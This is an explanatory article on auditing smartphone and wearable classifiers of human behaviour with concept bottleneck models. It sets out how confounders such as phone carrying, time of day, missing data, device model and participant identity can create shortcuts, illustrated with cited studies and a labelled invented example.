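# Using concept bottleneck models to detect reliance on confounded proxies

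## What a concept bottleneck can show about a classifier

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates a set of properties people have named in advance, such as "wing colour" for a photograph of a bird, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Because people can read the estimates, a CBM may help with the common problem of models getting the right answers for the wrong reasons. This problem matters a lot for models that infer human behaviour from phones and watches, because the sensors also pick up other things, such as whether the person had the device with them and what time of day it was.

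### Proxies, confounders and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers usually train one on many examples that come with the correct category, called the label, and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. Suppose a clinic wants to spot the days on which a patient withdraws from other people. No sensor directly measures withdrawal, the target behaviour, so the clinic needs a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in its place. Daily steps are a plausible choice because people who stay in and see nobody probably also walk less.

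A phone's step count is itself a proxy for walking, so the clinic relies on two successive inferences. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this "proxy hopping" in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. Their example is a project that inferred walking from a phone's accelerometer (its motion sensor) and then emotion from the walking. They warn that errors can compound from one inference to the next.

The phone counts steps only while someone carries it. Amagasa, Kamada and colleagues (2019), in *How Well iPhones Measure Steps in Free-Living Conditions*, asked 54 adults to use their iPhones as usual for a week while wearing a pedometer at the waist. The phones recorded 9,253 steps a day on average and the pedometers 10,530, a shortfall of 12%. The phones missed 929 steps a day for people who almost always carried them and 3,036 for people who seldom did. Only four people were in the "seldom" group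 and the trend was of borderline significance (P = .08), so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is unsurprising. The phones also missed more steps for women than for men (1,847 against 664), and most of the women kept the phone in a bag while nearly all the men kept it in a pocket. When a measurement error varies between people in this way, a classifier can exploit it.

Other studies support this. In *Apple Watch 6 vs. Galaxy Watch 4*, which compared devices against a motion sensor worn on the thigh for 24 hours, phone apps had an average error of 29.6%, compared with 6.4% and 10.5% for the two watches. Researchers who depend on phone data also have to decide how to interpret empty records. *Smartphone-Based Digital Peer Support for a Walking Intervention Among Public Officers* excluded days with zero steps because participants might have forgotten their phones, but kept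 days with few steps because the researchers could not tell a recording problem from a quiet day. In *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions*, a nine-week study of older adults with depression, an algorithm guessed from other signs of phone use which days participants had not used their phones. The researchers treated those days as missing and filled in estimates.

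Now suppose that people also tend to leave their phones at home on withdrawn days. A low step count then goes with withdrawal both because people walk less and because they aren't carrying their phones, and a classifier can do well on the second association alone. In machine learning, phone-carrying would commonly be called a confounder, meaning a variable associated with both the data and the label that lets a classifier score well without measuring the target behaviour. Statisticians use the word more strictly, for a common cause of two other variables. Night shifts might be one, if the worker has to keep the phone in a locker and sees less of friends because of the job. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning. The looser sense is more useful for an audit, since a classifier can exploit an association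 whatever its cause, but the cause matters when someone has to decide what to do about it.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions such as the real world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a correlation as spurious when it links the label to features that are irrelevant to the task as people intend it. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

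Under this definition, whether relying on a feature is a shortcut depends on what a clinic means to measure, which no algorithm can determine. Leaving the phone at home could be a symptom of withdrawal, and the clinic might choose to use it as one. But if the clinic believes it is measuring activity, the same reliance is a fault, and it will cause errors when a patient buys a smartwatch and stops carrying the phone.

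A model can take the shortcut even when the relevant signal is available, partly because training supplies inputs and labels but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. Training also tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn, and a spurious feature with less noise can predict the label better than the relevant one. The survey cites models that judged the quality of sheet metal from sensor data and relied on the speed of production instead of the forces applied to the metal. Similarly, a phone lying still for ten hours is probably a cleaner signal than a person's walking.

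High accuracy does not rule any of this out. If the test days come from the same people with the same habits as the training days, the shortcut works on both.

### The two parts of the model

A CBM has the form f(g(x)). The input x might be one day of sensor data. The concept predictor g turns x into k scores, one for each named concept, and the label predictor f turns those scores into the predicted label. Developers train g to make each score match its concept, so every training example needs concept labels as well as the final label, but the trained model needs only x to make a prediction.

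The idea goes back to two computer-vision papers from 2009. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues) compared faces through 65 describable traits, and *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling) recognised animals through 85 attributes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea for modern neural networks and gave it its present name.

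Koh and colleagues measured task accuracy, which is how well f(g(x)) predicts the label, and concept accuracy, which is how well g(x) predicts the concepts on average. They tested models that graded arthritis in knee x-rays through 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and models that identified birds in photographs as one of 200 species through 112 attributes. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce task accuracy. The typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck models misidentified between 20% and 24% of the photographs, depending on the training method, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the individual attributes wrong.

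An auditor needs to measure both task accuracy and concept accuracy, because a model can score high on the first and low on the second. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained CBMs on simple pictures of coloured shapes and gradually reduced the weight that training gave to the concept labels. Task accuracy stayed nearly perfect while agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. Such a model still has units labelled "red" and "circle", but their values no longer indicate whether a shape is red or a circle.

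### The reasoning behind the audit

An ordinary network can use anything in the sensor record, and it is hard to see what it used. In a CBM, the data can affect the answer only through the concept scores. The auditor therefore adds a nuisance concept, "phone carried", to give the suspected confounder its own score, separate from concepts that belong to the behaviour, such as "walked at least 30 minutes". If the model depends on phone-carrying, this should show in how f uses the "phone carried" score. In the simplest case, f is a weighted sum and the auditor can read off the weight. The auditor can also overwrite the score by hand and check whether the prediction changes.

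The 65 traits that Kumar and colleagues used in 2009 included "flash lighting" and "blurry", which are close to nuisance concepts because they describe the photograph rather than the face. For two pictures of the same actress, the scores for flash and shiny skin differed sharply while the other plotted scores were mostly similar, so a reader could see which differences came from the camera.

Koh and colleagues stress that editing a predicted concept shows how the model would respond, not what would happen if someone changed the concept in reality. In their example, swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it, and a CBM can still use it effectively. Similarly, a large weight on "phone carried" would not be evidence that leaving a phone at home makes anyone withdraw.

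The argument needs three conditions.

*The bottleneck represents the confounder.* CBMs are built on the assumption that the concepts capture everything in the input that helps predict the label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, points out that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the missing information is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks into the scores of other concepts. The model may therefore rely on the phone even if "phone carried" is not on the list.

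An experiment by Koh and colleagues, run for another purpose, illustrates the danger. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own type of scene in training, then shuffled the pairing for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong, and the best bottleneck models got 48.2% wrong. The bottleneck probably helped because species with different backgrounds share attributes, which weakens the link between any one attribute and a scene. But 48.2% is far above the 20% to 24% error on the original photographs, and the error on individual attributes roughly doubled, to about 7%. Some of the increase may be due to the artificial pictures. The rest looks like the background influencing the answer through concepts that are nominally about birds. None of the 112 concepts was about background, so reading the list of concepts would not have revealed this.

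A concept score may not measure only the concept it is named after. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that if wings always appear against blue sky in the training pictures, a detector may treat blue as evidence of wings even though it learned from correct labels. Similarly, if g computes a score for "walked at least 30 minutes" from steps recorded by a phone, the score will be low both when the person stayed in and when they went for a walk but left the phone at home. This makes it a confounded proxy concept, because its name refers only to the behaviour but its value partly reflects a confounder, whether the person carried the phone. High concept accuracy doesn't rule out this problem, because the validation data may contain the same correlation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) lists this as a limitation of all CBMs. The final layer can be inspected,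 but the concept predictor is still a black box, and there is no systematic way to check whether it learned a concept as intended.

One condition is that only information about the concepts passes through the bottleneck. A concept score is usually a continuous number, and small differences in it can carry information unrelated to the concept, a problem known as leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard design does not prevent this. Training rewards each component of the bottleneck for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information, so in the worst case one component could encode the entire input and still meet the objective. Some designs also break the condition deliberately, by connecting the input directly to the label to make up for missing concepts.

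When one of these conditions fails, the most likely result is false reassurance. The label predictor puts little weight on "phone carried", so the auditor concludes that the classifier doesn't rely on it, but phone-carrying still affects the prediction by another route. A heavy weight on a well-measured nuisance concept is easier to trust than a light one, so most of the work in an audit goes into checking that a light weight really means little reliance.

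A CBM is itself a classifier, so what it shows may not apply to an ordinary network the clinic already uses. Even if both are trained on the same data, they may depend on different things. One alternative is to train the bottleneck to imitate the existing network. *AnyBottle* (2026), which describes a method of this kind, cautions that if the original relies on a shortcut, a faithful bottleneck "may reproduce rather than expose that shortcut". An auditor wants the bottleneck to reproduce the shortcut and also to identify it by name, which again depends on having the right concepts in the list.

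The literature on CBMs offers little evidence of how often the conditions hold for phone data. Knab and colleagues found that more than 80% of the papers they surveyed use only image data, and they list just two that use time series, the form sensor data take.

### A running example

An invented example illustrates the audit. A classifier receives one day of a person's phone data and labels the day as withdrawn (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The true labels come from a source other than the phone, such as a daily questionnaire, and half the days are withdrawn. For each day, D = 1 if the person carried the phone, and A = 1 if the person walked for at least 30 minutes, whether or not the phone was there to record it.

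People carry the phone on 90% of days that are not withdrawn and 30% of withdrawn days. They walk for at least 30 minutes on 70% of days that are not withdrawn and 40% of withdrawn days. We assume A and D are independent given Y, so among days of the same kind, people are as likely to walk with the phone as without it. This is surely not exactly true in real life, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Of 500 days that are not withdrawn, for instance, 500 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 315 include both the phone and a walk. The combinations over 1,000 days are as follows.

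| | Not withdrawn (Y = 0) | Withdrawn (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone carried, walked (D = 1, A = 1) | 315 | 60 |
| Phone carried, did not walk (D = 1, A = 0) | 135 | 90 |
| Phone left behind, walked (D = 0, A = 1) | 35 | 140 |
| Phone left behind, did not walk (D = 0, A = 0) | 15 | 210 |
| All days | 500 | 500 |

The phone records steps only in the two rows where D = 1. On the 175 days in the third row, the person took a proper walk but the phone did not record it.

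## Listing what else could explain the classifier's success

Before anyone trains a model, counting can show how well a suspected confounder predicts the label on its own. In the invented data, a rule that labels a day withdrawn whenever the person left the phone behind is right on 800 of the 1,000 days. A rule that uses only whether the person really walked for 30 minutes is right on 650. The clinic knows neither fact for certain, but it has the phone's record. A rule that labels a day withdrawn whenever the phone recorded no such walk is right on 755. The faulty record predicts withdrawal better than actual walking does because 140 of the 175 walks that the phone missed took place on withdrawn days.

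A developer who looked only at the 75.5% would probably be pleased. The auditor can make the comparison only for confounders that somebody recorded, so rival explanations should be listed before training, and before data collection if possible.

### Stating the claim

The list starts with a sentence about what the classifier is supposed to measure. The clinic might write, "From one day of phone data, the classifier estimates whether the patient withdrew from other people, by measuring how much the patient moved about." The last clause specifies movement, so the auditor can list the other things that affect phone data. Without that clause, anything that predicts the label would count as success.

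Each alternative factor on the list needs an explanation of how it changes the sensor data and why it would correlate with the label in this dataset. A motion sensor that reads slightly high changes the data, but that doesn't help a classifier unless such sensors are more common among withdrawn patients.

The target behaviour of one classifier can be a confounder for another. The clinic wants to measure physical activity, but that activity makes stress harder to detect. In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2025) describe a Fitbit watch algorithm designed to detect stress from heart rate, sweat and skin temperature. They tested it on 45 people in a staged stress test and 87 in daily life. Exercise, water on the sensor and a loose strap can all produce changes that look like arousal, so they added filters to remove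 the affected minutes.

*Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much stronger the signal from exertion is than the signal from psychological stress. Six adults rested, cycled hard, or went through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic, each on a separate day. Average heart rate rose from 68 to 176 beats a minute during cycling, but only to 97 during the interview and arithmetic. Using the wearable signals alone, a classifier recognised 83% of the cycling periods but only 50% of the psychological stress periods, mistaking the other half for rest. The sample is tiny, but if people in daily life tend to report stress when they are also rushing about, exertion would be much easier for a classifier to learn than stress.

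For phone or watch data, almost any list of alternative explanations should include whether the participant was carrying or wearing the device, the time, missing data, the device model, and the participant's identity.

### Carrying and wearing the device

A phone on a desk records nothing about its owner's walking, so whether people carry their phones affects every feature that depends on motion. In *Wear is your mobile?*, Van Laerhoven, Borazio and Burdinski (2015) gave 51 people a wrist sensor and compared its movements with those of their phones, in most cases for one to two weeks. People had their phones on them 22% of the time overall and 36% of the time between 9:00 and 23:00. Individual averages ranged from 4% to 53%. The method relies on the phone and wrist moving together, so it may miss phones in people's pockets when they are sitting still. Habits may also have changed since 2015.

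Other studies give very different figures. In *Patient Engagement in a Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study of Opioid Use Disorder*, 62 participants carried their phones for at least eight hours on 94% of days, and for an average of 21 hours a day. The 21 hours must include time in bed, so "carrying" evidently means different things in the two studies. An auditor has to decide which meaning matters, and for a step count, "carrying" should surely mean having the phone on the body.

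Carrying habits also vary between groups of people, so they can correlate with the label. *Do you have your smartphone with you?* (Keusch, Wenz and Conrad, 2022) surveyed two samples of German smartphone owners (3,956 and 2,525 people) about habits that interfere with measuring movement, physical activity and sleep, such as not keeping the phone close by, switching it off or sharing it. These habits differed with people's sociodemographic characteristics and the features of their phones. *Using Smartphones for Passive and Active Data Collection in Older Populations* (Keusch, 2023) reports that several of them become more likely with age. Among the teenagers in *Feasibility and Performance Test of a Real-Time Sensor-Informed Context-Sensitive Ecological Momentary Assessment*, girls were more than three times as likely as boys to have the phone within reach but not on their bodies. If a condition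 is more common in one sex or age group, a classifier could pick up part of that difference from how people carry their phones.

The largest body of evidence linking device wear to mental health comes from All of Us, an American research programme that combines health records, surveys and device data. Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Population differences in wearable device wear time*, studied 11,901 participants who owned a Fitbit. People who reported depressive symptoms wore it on 6 percentage points fewer days than people who didn't. For people with a diagnosis of major depression, the difference was 60 points. The researchers suggest that diagnosed cases are more severe, but severity alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, and the way the diagnosed group's records were assembled may also contribute.

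Researchers often discard days on which a participant wore the device for less than 10 hours. In a comparison of 14,820 people, Hurwitz and colleagues found that this rule, together with limits on implausible step counts, discarded 74.4% of the days from people with major depression and 20.9% of the days from everyone else. The Fitbit recorded no steps on 72% of the days from people with major depression and on 14% of the other days. (The invented example, in which people leave the phone behind on 70% of withdrawn days and 10% of the rest, is fairly realistic.) Of the days with at least some steps, the rule discarded about 8% in both groups. The groups therefore differ mainly in whether the device recorded anything that day, and a lower threshold would recover very little information about activity.

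The apparent effect of depression on activity depends on how the researchers handled these days. Under the 10-hour rule, people with major depression took 999 fewer steps a day than others. When the model adjusted for hours of wear and kept all the days, the gap was 796. When the researchers compared days with equal wear, it fell to 402 and was no longer statistically significant (P = .065), though this comparison used only 7% of the days. Differences in wear probably explain some of the gap, but it is hard to know how much because the researchers counted an hour as worn only if it contained steps. Someone who sits still all afternoon looks the same in the data as someone who has taken the watch off, so adjusting for this measure of wear can also remove some of the real difference in activity.

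### Time of day and day of the week

Many sensor readings, including light, screen use, heart rate and location, vary with the time of day. Participants in the study by Van Laerhoven and colleagues had their phones on them 34% of the time between 9:00 and 18:00 but 8% of the time at night. The label can also vary with the day of the week. If the clinic's patients see colleagues at work from Monday to Friday, their withdrawn days will cluster at weekends, and a classifier could do well by recognising a weekend from how late the patient first picks up the phone.

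Few studies seem to have measured how well the hour and weekday alone predict mood or stress, although this is easy to test by training a model on just those two inputs and comparing its accuracy with the full classifier's. The best evidence of how strong such a signal can be comes from hospital records. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) predicted which of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals would be alive three years later. For each type of laboratory test, they compared how well survival was predicted by the result and by the timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test of the same kind). For 174 types of test, at least one of the two improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

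For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, while at 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is seriously ill, so the hour of the test reflects their judgement. The pattern is similar for days of the week. Patients with normal counts on a Sunday survived at about the same rate as patients with abnormal counts on a Wednesday.

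A model that learned this would predict survival well, but it would be wrong to say it did so from blood chemistry. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers first attributed a 24-hour pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body's daily rhythm, but later work showed that it came at least partly from staff taking more samples from sicker patients. Some laboratory values do vary over the day, so a time effect can reflect both biology and hospital routine.

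In a laboratory, researchers can keep time of day from becoming a confound. Kaya and colleagues held every session between noon and 3 pm because cortisol, the stress hormone they measured, surges after waking. If they had held the rest sessions in the morning and the stress sessions in the afternoon, a classifier could have distinguished them by time of day. Researchers can't schedule a patient's bad days, so for data from daily life, the list has to include the hour and the weekday.

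### Missing data

Software may record a gap in the data as a zero, fill it with an estimate, or leave a blank that the developers later turn into a feature such as "hours of data". Keusch lists technical causes of gaps, such as a flat battery, a journey underground or an iPhone that blocks location tracking in the background. He also lists behavioural causes, such as leaving the device at home, refusing a permission or switching the phone off in certain places. A classifier can use gaps from any of these causes if they happen more often on one kind of day.

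Most participants in *Wear is your mobile?* tended to take the wrist sensor off at weekends for leisure activities or family celebrations, partly because it was uncomfortable under a shirt. A gap in their data might therefore mean that they were with other people rather than withdrawn, and an auditor who assumed that missing data always indicates a bad day would get the direction of the link wrong.

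Some gaps in the data result from the device's design. The watch that Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues used measures skin conductance only while the wearer is awake and not exercising, so the presence of a reading alone indicates something about what the wearer is doing.

Labels can also be missing. In *PULSE*, a study of phone sensing in cancer survivors, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) note that in some groups, people's mood predicts whether they will ignore the next questionnaire. If patients skip the clinic's questionnaire on their worst days, their most withdrawn days never enter the training data. Sensor readings can also determine which moments get a label. In the Fitbit study, an earlier stress detector based on heart rate triggered many of the questionnaires, and randomly timed ones filled the longer gaps. The labelled moments therefore included raised heart rates more often than an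 ordinary day would, and accuracy on those moments may differ from accuracy over a whole day.

Discarding incomplete days doesn't solve the problem. If the clinic dropped every day on which the patient left the phone behind, it would lose 350 of the 500 withdrawn days and 50 of the others. Withdrawn days would then make up 25% of the remaining 600 instead of half. The walking rates would stay at 40% and 70%, but only because the example assumes that carrying the phone and walking are independent on days of the same kind. With real patients, the days on which a withdrawn person carries the phone are probably unusual in other ways.

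### The model of the device

Two phones carried by the same person can produce different data. In *Validation of a smartphone app to map social networks of proximity*, an app searched for other participants' phones nearby to work out who spent time with whom. Android phones scanned 5.6 times an hour on average and iPhones 1.1 times, though the study had only 21 participants. If a clinic used the number of encounters as a sign of withdrawal, a fivefold difference would make iPhone owners appear to meet fewer people unless the developers corrected for it.

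*Wear is your mobile?* reports that the researchers' app sometimes stopped recording, especially on older phones with slow processors and during calls. On such a phone, a gap in the motion data could be a sign of a call, and therefore of social contact.

The phone's model can correlate with the label because people don't choose phones at random. Keusch summarises a German survey that compared phone owners with the whole population on measures such as social inclusion and social network size. After adjustment for demographic differences, the estimates for Android owners were close to those for the whole population, but some estimates for iPhone owners were off by as much as 11 percentage points. A study's design can also create the correlation. If the clinic lends a cheap phone to each referred patient and lets healthy volunteers use their own, the phone's model predicts the label almost perfectly.

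### The identity of the participant

Gait, sleeping hours, routes and phone habits often differ more between people than between one person's good and bad days. A classifier can therefore learn to identify the person and predict that person's usual label. Suppose half the patients are withdrawn on nine days in ten and the other half on one day in ten. A classifier that only identified patients would be right 90% of the time on new days from the same patients, but no better than chance on new patients. It would also miss every change within a patient, which is presumably what the clinic wants to detect.

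For this reason, the way developers split the data matters. If they assign days at random to training and testing, most patients appear in both. In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) consider random splits inadequate and keep each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set when they test how well a model generalises to new users. Their dataset holds 53,139 reports of mood and stress from 282 students at a Korean university, collected in three yearly waves with phones and Fitbits.

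Models have performed poorly on new groups of people. The GLOBEM benchmark tested 18 algorithms for detecting depression on four datasets from successive years at a single American university. Even within that university, many results were near chance when a model trained on one dataset was tested on another, according to Wang and colleagues. They also describe one study in which models inferred mood poorly across countries but much better after adjustment to a particular country, and another in which pooling datasets helped only some of the time. In *EmoPhone*, methods designed for new groups gave small or unreliable gains over a basic neural network, and none beat standard models built from decision trees when the test data came from a different year.

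Some of these models had probably learned confounders, but their failures don't prove it. Zhang and colleagues point out that their waves differ in participants, devices, procedures and labels all at once, so a drop in accuracy can't be assigned to any one of these. The same behaviour may also mean different things in different people. A day of 500 steps is alarming for a keen walker and ordinary for someone who seldom goes out. Models adjusted to one group could succeed by picking up either that group's real patterns or its local shortcuts. Cross-dataset failure is a good reason to carry out an audit, but the auditor can't tell from it which explanation to suspect.

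### Three ways a rival becomes associated with the label

In the invented data, people carry the phone on 90% of ordinary days and 30% of withdrawn days. At least three causal explanations could account for this difference, and they have different consequences.

A common cause could affect both carrying and withdrawal. Age could do this if the clinic's older patients are more likely to leave the phone in a drawer and to live alone. Carrying and withdrawal would then be associated without either causing the other, and the association would weaken among patients of similar age. The remedy is to record the common cause and compare patients who are similar in that respect.

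*Selection into the study* can create an association among participants that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose withdrawn people generally carry their phones as much as anyone else. The clinic recruits volunteers through an advertisement in a phone app, which mostly reaches people who constantly carry their phones. It also enrols patients whom doctors refer for withdrawal, whatever their phone habits. The withdrawn participants will then carry their phones less than the others. A classifier that learned this would lose its advantage as soon as the clinic used it on people recruited another way.

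Selection is common in this kind of research. Keusch cites a Dutch travel study in which more than 40% of people under 50 took part, compared with 16% of those aged 70 or over. The Fitbit owners in All of Us had bought their own devices, and Hurwitz and colleagues suspect that the men who shared their data were unusually interested in their health. Requiring complete data also selects people, though not always in the same direction. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the hospital records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients classed as severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients. Requiring a minimum amount of data therefore favours sick people in hospital records, but in the Fitbit data it removes a much larger share of days from people with depression than from others.

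Low wear time could be a consequence of depression, since a depressed person may stop bothering to charge the watch or put it on. Wear time would then be a real signal of depression, and it may generalize to new groups of patients better than an association that depends on age or recruitment. But it still wouldn't measure activity, and it would stop working if something else changed how often patients wore the watch. For example, if a clinic sent daily reminders to wear the watch, its patients' scores could improve while their mood stayed the same.

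The association alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but following people over time can help. Hurwitz and colleagues compared how often people wore the Fitbit before and after a diagnosis. The share of days on which people wore it fell by about 8 percentage points among those without any mental disorder, and it didn't fall significantly more among those with a diagnosis. In a broader comparison with people who had no chronic condition, daily wear fell by an extra 0.42 hours after a diagnosis of a mental disorder. These results are weak support for the idea that depression itself reduces wear. They don't refute it either, because symptoms often start well before a doctor records them, so some people may already have been ill during part of the "before" period.

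### Deciding which rivals would be faults

Knowing the causal story wouldn't settle whether the classifier is at fault. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat the timing of tests as noise, because it holds information about patients' health that a model can use. Hurwitz and colleagues make a similar argument about wear time. They are right if the aim is to find people who may be ill. But relying on this information becomes a problem when a developer presents the output as a measurement of something narrower, such as activity, and a doctor responds by advising the patient to walk more.

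The clinic therefore needs to decide in advance how it would judge each kind of reliance. Its judgments might look like this for two claims.

| Rival | "The classifier measures how active the patient was" | "The classifier flags days on which the patient probably withdrew" |
|---|---|---|
| Phone carried | Fault | Acceptable while patients' carrying habits stay the same |
| Hour or weekday | Fault | Doubtful, since it raises the score for every patient at once |
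| Missing data | Fault | Acceptable if the patient's behaviour causes the gap, a fault if the phone's software does |
| Phone model | Fault | Fault |
| Patient's identity | Fault | Fault, since it can't separate one patient's withdrawn days from the rest |

People could reasonably dispute some of these entries, especially in the right-hand column. It's better to do that before the results are in, when nobody has a successful classifier to defend. The clinic in the running example makes the activity claim, so it has to count reliance on any of the five as a fault.

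## Choosing the concepts and obtaining labels for them

Once the clinic has its list of rivals, it can make each one a concept in the bottleneck, alongside concepts for the behaviour itself. Labelling these concepts is usually harder than choosing them, because sensor data are difficult to read by eye. A person can easily name the colour of a bird's wing in a photograph, but can't tell with confidence from a day of motion readings whether the phone was in a handbag.

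### Behaviour concepts and nuisance concepts

The clinic claims that its classifier measures how active the patient was, so the behaviour concepts should describe activity, for example "walked at least 30 minutes" and "sat or lay down for most of the day". The nuisance concepts come from the rival explanations: "phone carried", "weekend", "hours without data" and "phone model". Each concept needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. For a step count, "phone carried" might mean that the patient had the phone on them for at least half the time they were moving about.

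Patient identity is easy to label, since every patient has a study number, but it is hard to use as a concept because each value belongs to one patient and doesn't apply to patients the model has never seen. As well as splitting the data by patient, the clinic could use traits that many patients share, such as age group, as nuisance concepts.

The clinic should also look for concepts that mix behaviour with a confounder. One way is to imagine the patient doing the same things with the phone somewhere else, and ask whether the concept's value would change. "Walked at least 30 minutes" passes this check if the label comes from something other than the phone, while "took few steps according to the phone" fails. Published lists can contain mixed concepts too. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (Wang, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) uses five concepts,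 one of which is "Activity regularity and adherence". If adherence means wearing the device as instructed, this score could change because the person's routine changed or because the watch was on its charger. Splitting it into two concepts would let an auditor distinguish these cases.

Nuisance concepts need the same check. "Phone inactive" can describe the patient as well as the device, because it also covers a patient who sits on the sofa all day with the phone in a pocket.

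### When the list is complete enough

If "phone carried" is not on the list, no weight can belong to it, however much the model depends on the phone.

In principle, a list is complete when the rest of the sensor record would give no further help in predicting the label to someone who already knew the concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a score for explaining an existing network:

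completeness = (best accuracy using only the concept scores − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original network − chance accuracy)

A score of 0 means that the concepts predict the label no better than guessing, and 1 means that they do as well as the network.

In the running example, suppose an ordinary network can infer from the phone's data whether the patient carried the phone and, if so, whether the patient walked. Its best possible accuracy on the prediction task is 80%. An accurate score for "walked at least 30 minutes" gives 65% by itself, so that concept alone has a completeness of (65 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.5. Adding "phone carried" raises this to 1. The auditor can tell from the low score that the shorter list lacks something, but not what it lacks. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) likewise infers that if the concept scores can't reproduce a model's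 output, the model is probably using information the concepts don't capture.

The warning fails if the confounder affects the concept scores. Suppose the walking score comes from the phone's step count, which also depends on whether the phone was carried. The score then predicts the label with 75.5% accuracy, and completeness rises to 0.85. The list looks nearly complete even though walking is the only concept on it and "phone carried" is still missing.

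A list can also score high without containing the right concepts. "Phone carried" scores 1 on its own, so an automatic procedure that kept only concepts that raised accuracy would drop walking. But walking still helps to predict withdrawal. On days when the patient carried the phone, 16% of days with a walk are withdrawn days, compared with 40% of days without one. Walking doesn't raise accuracy because "not withdrawn" is the better guess in both cases.

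It is also hard to judge from the listed concepts how much a missing one matters. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each concept is a fair coin toss and the label depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. Someone who knows every toss but one can only guess the label, so completeness is 0, and adding the last toss raises it to 1. Behavioural concepts are unlikely to interact this strongly, but phone-carrying does interact with others. For example, a low step count means something different when the phone is on a desk.

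Some models are accurate whatever concepts are on the list. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in a common design for images with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law, and accuracy on a 100-category task stayed above 85%. In this design, the steps from image features to concepts and from concepts to label are both linear, so together they amount to a single linear step that need not depend on the concept names. Before trusting the accuracy of its own model, the clinic could train a second model on a list of nonsense concepts and check that the second is less accurate.

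Tapli and colleagues also propose testing the concept list before training. They use a model trained on pictures and text to measure how well each concept matches each picture, convert the matches into proportions that sum to 1, and calculate the entropy. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all match about equally, and relevant lists tend to have lower entropy. This could help discard useless concepts, but a confounded proxy concept might well pass, since it can match the data closely.

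### How the list affects accuracy when the data change

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar studied the choice of concepts mathematically in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024). In their simplified linear setting, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions in the input representation, and k is the number of concepts. If the concepts capture everything relevant, the expected error is that of an ordinary model multiplied by

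1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1)).

With 512 dimensions and 100 examples, 50 concepts would cut the error by 18% and 200 concepts by 12%. If the concepts leave something out, the error gains another term, which matters more as the number of examples grows. In the accompanying experiments on photographs of ten kinds of object, lists of fewer than 100 concepts likewise did better with little data, and lists of more than 200 did better with plenty. A clinic with few labelled days should therefore keep its list short.

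A second result is that the model's bias grows with the overlap between a concept and the confounder, and disappears only if there is no overlap. To test this, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained models to distinguish cats from dogs on 1,700 pictures in which most dogs were outdoors and most cats indoors, then tested them on pictures with different proportions. The concept-based model was more accurate than one that used the raw representation, and its advantage increased with the imbalance. It also did better in 12 other tests in which the animals or vehicles appeared in new settings, typically by more than 10 percentage points.

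They had checked by hand that the list for cats and dogs contained no concepts about the environment. Leaving them out makes sense for someone who wants a robust model, but an auditor who left them out could not see how much the model relied on the setting. The remaining concepts also still overlapped with "indoor" and "outdoor", by 0.80 on average, compared with 1.65 with one another. The audit therefore needs the nuisance concepts on the list, even if the clinic later removes them from the model it uses.

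### What label errors do to the audit

Errors in a nuisance label tend to make the confounder look harmless. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point out that random noise in one concept shrinks its estimated weight and distorts the weights of the others. For a single noisy concept in a linear model, the weight is multiplied by the concept's true variance divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance.

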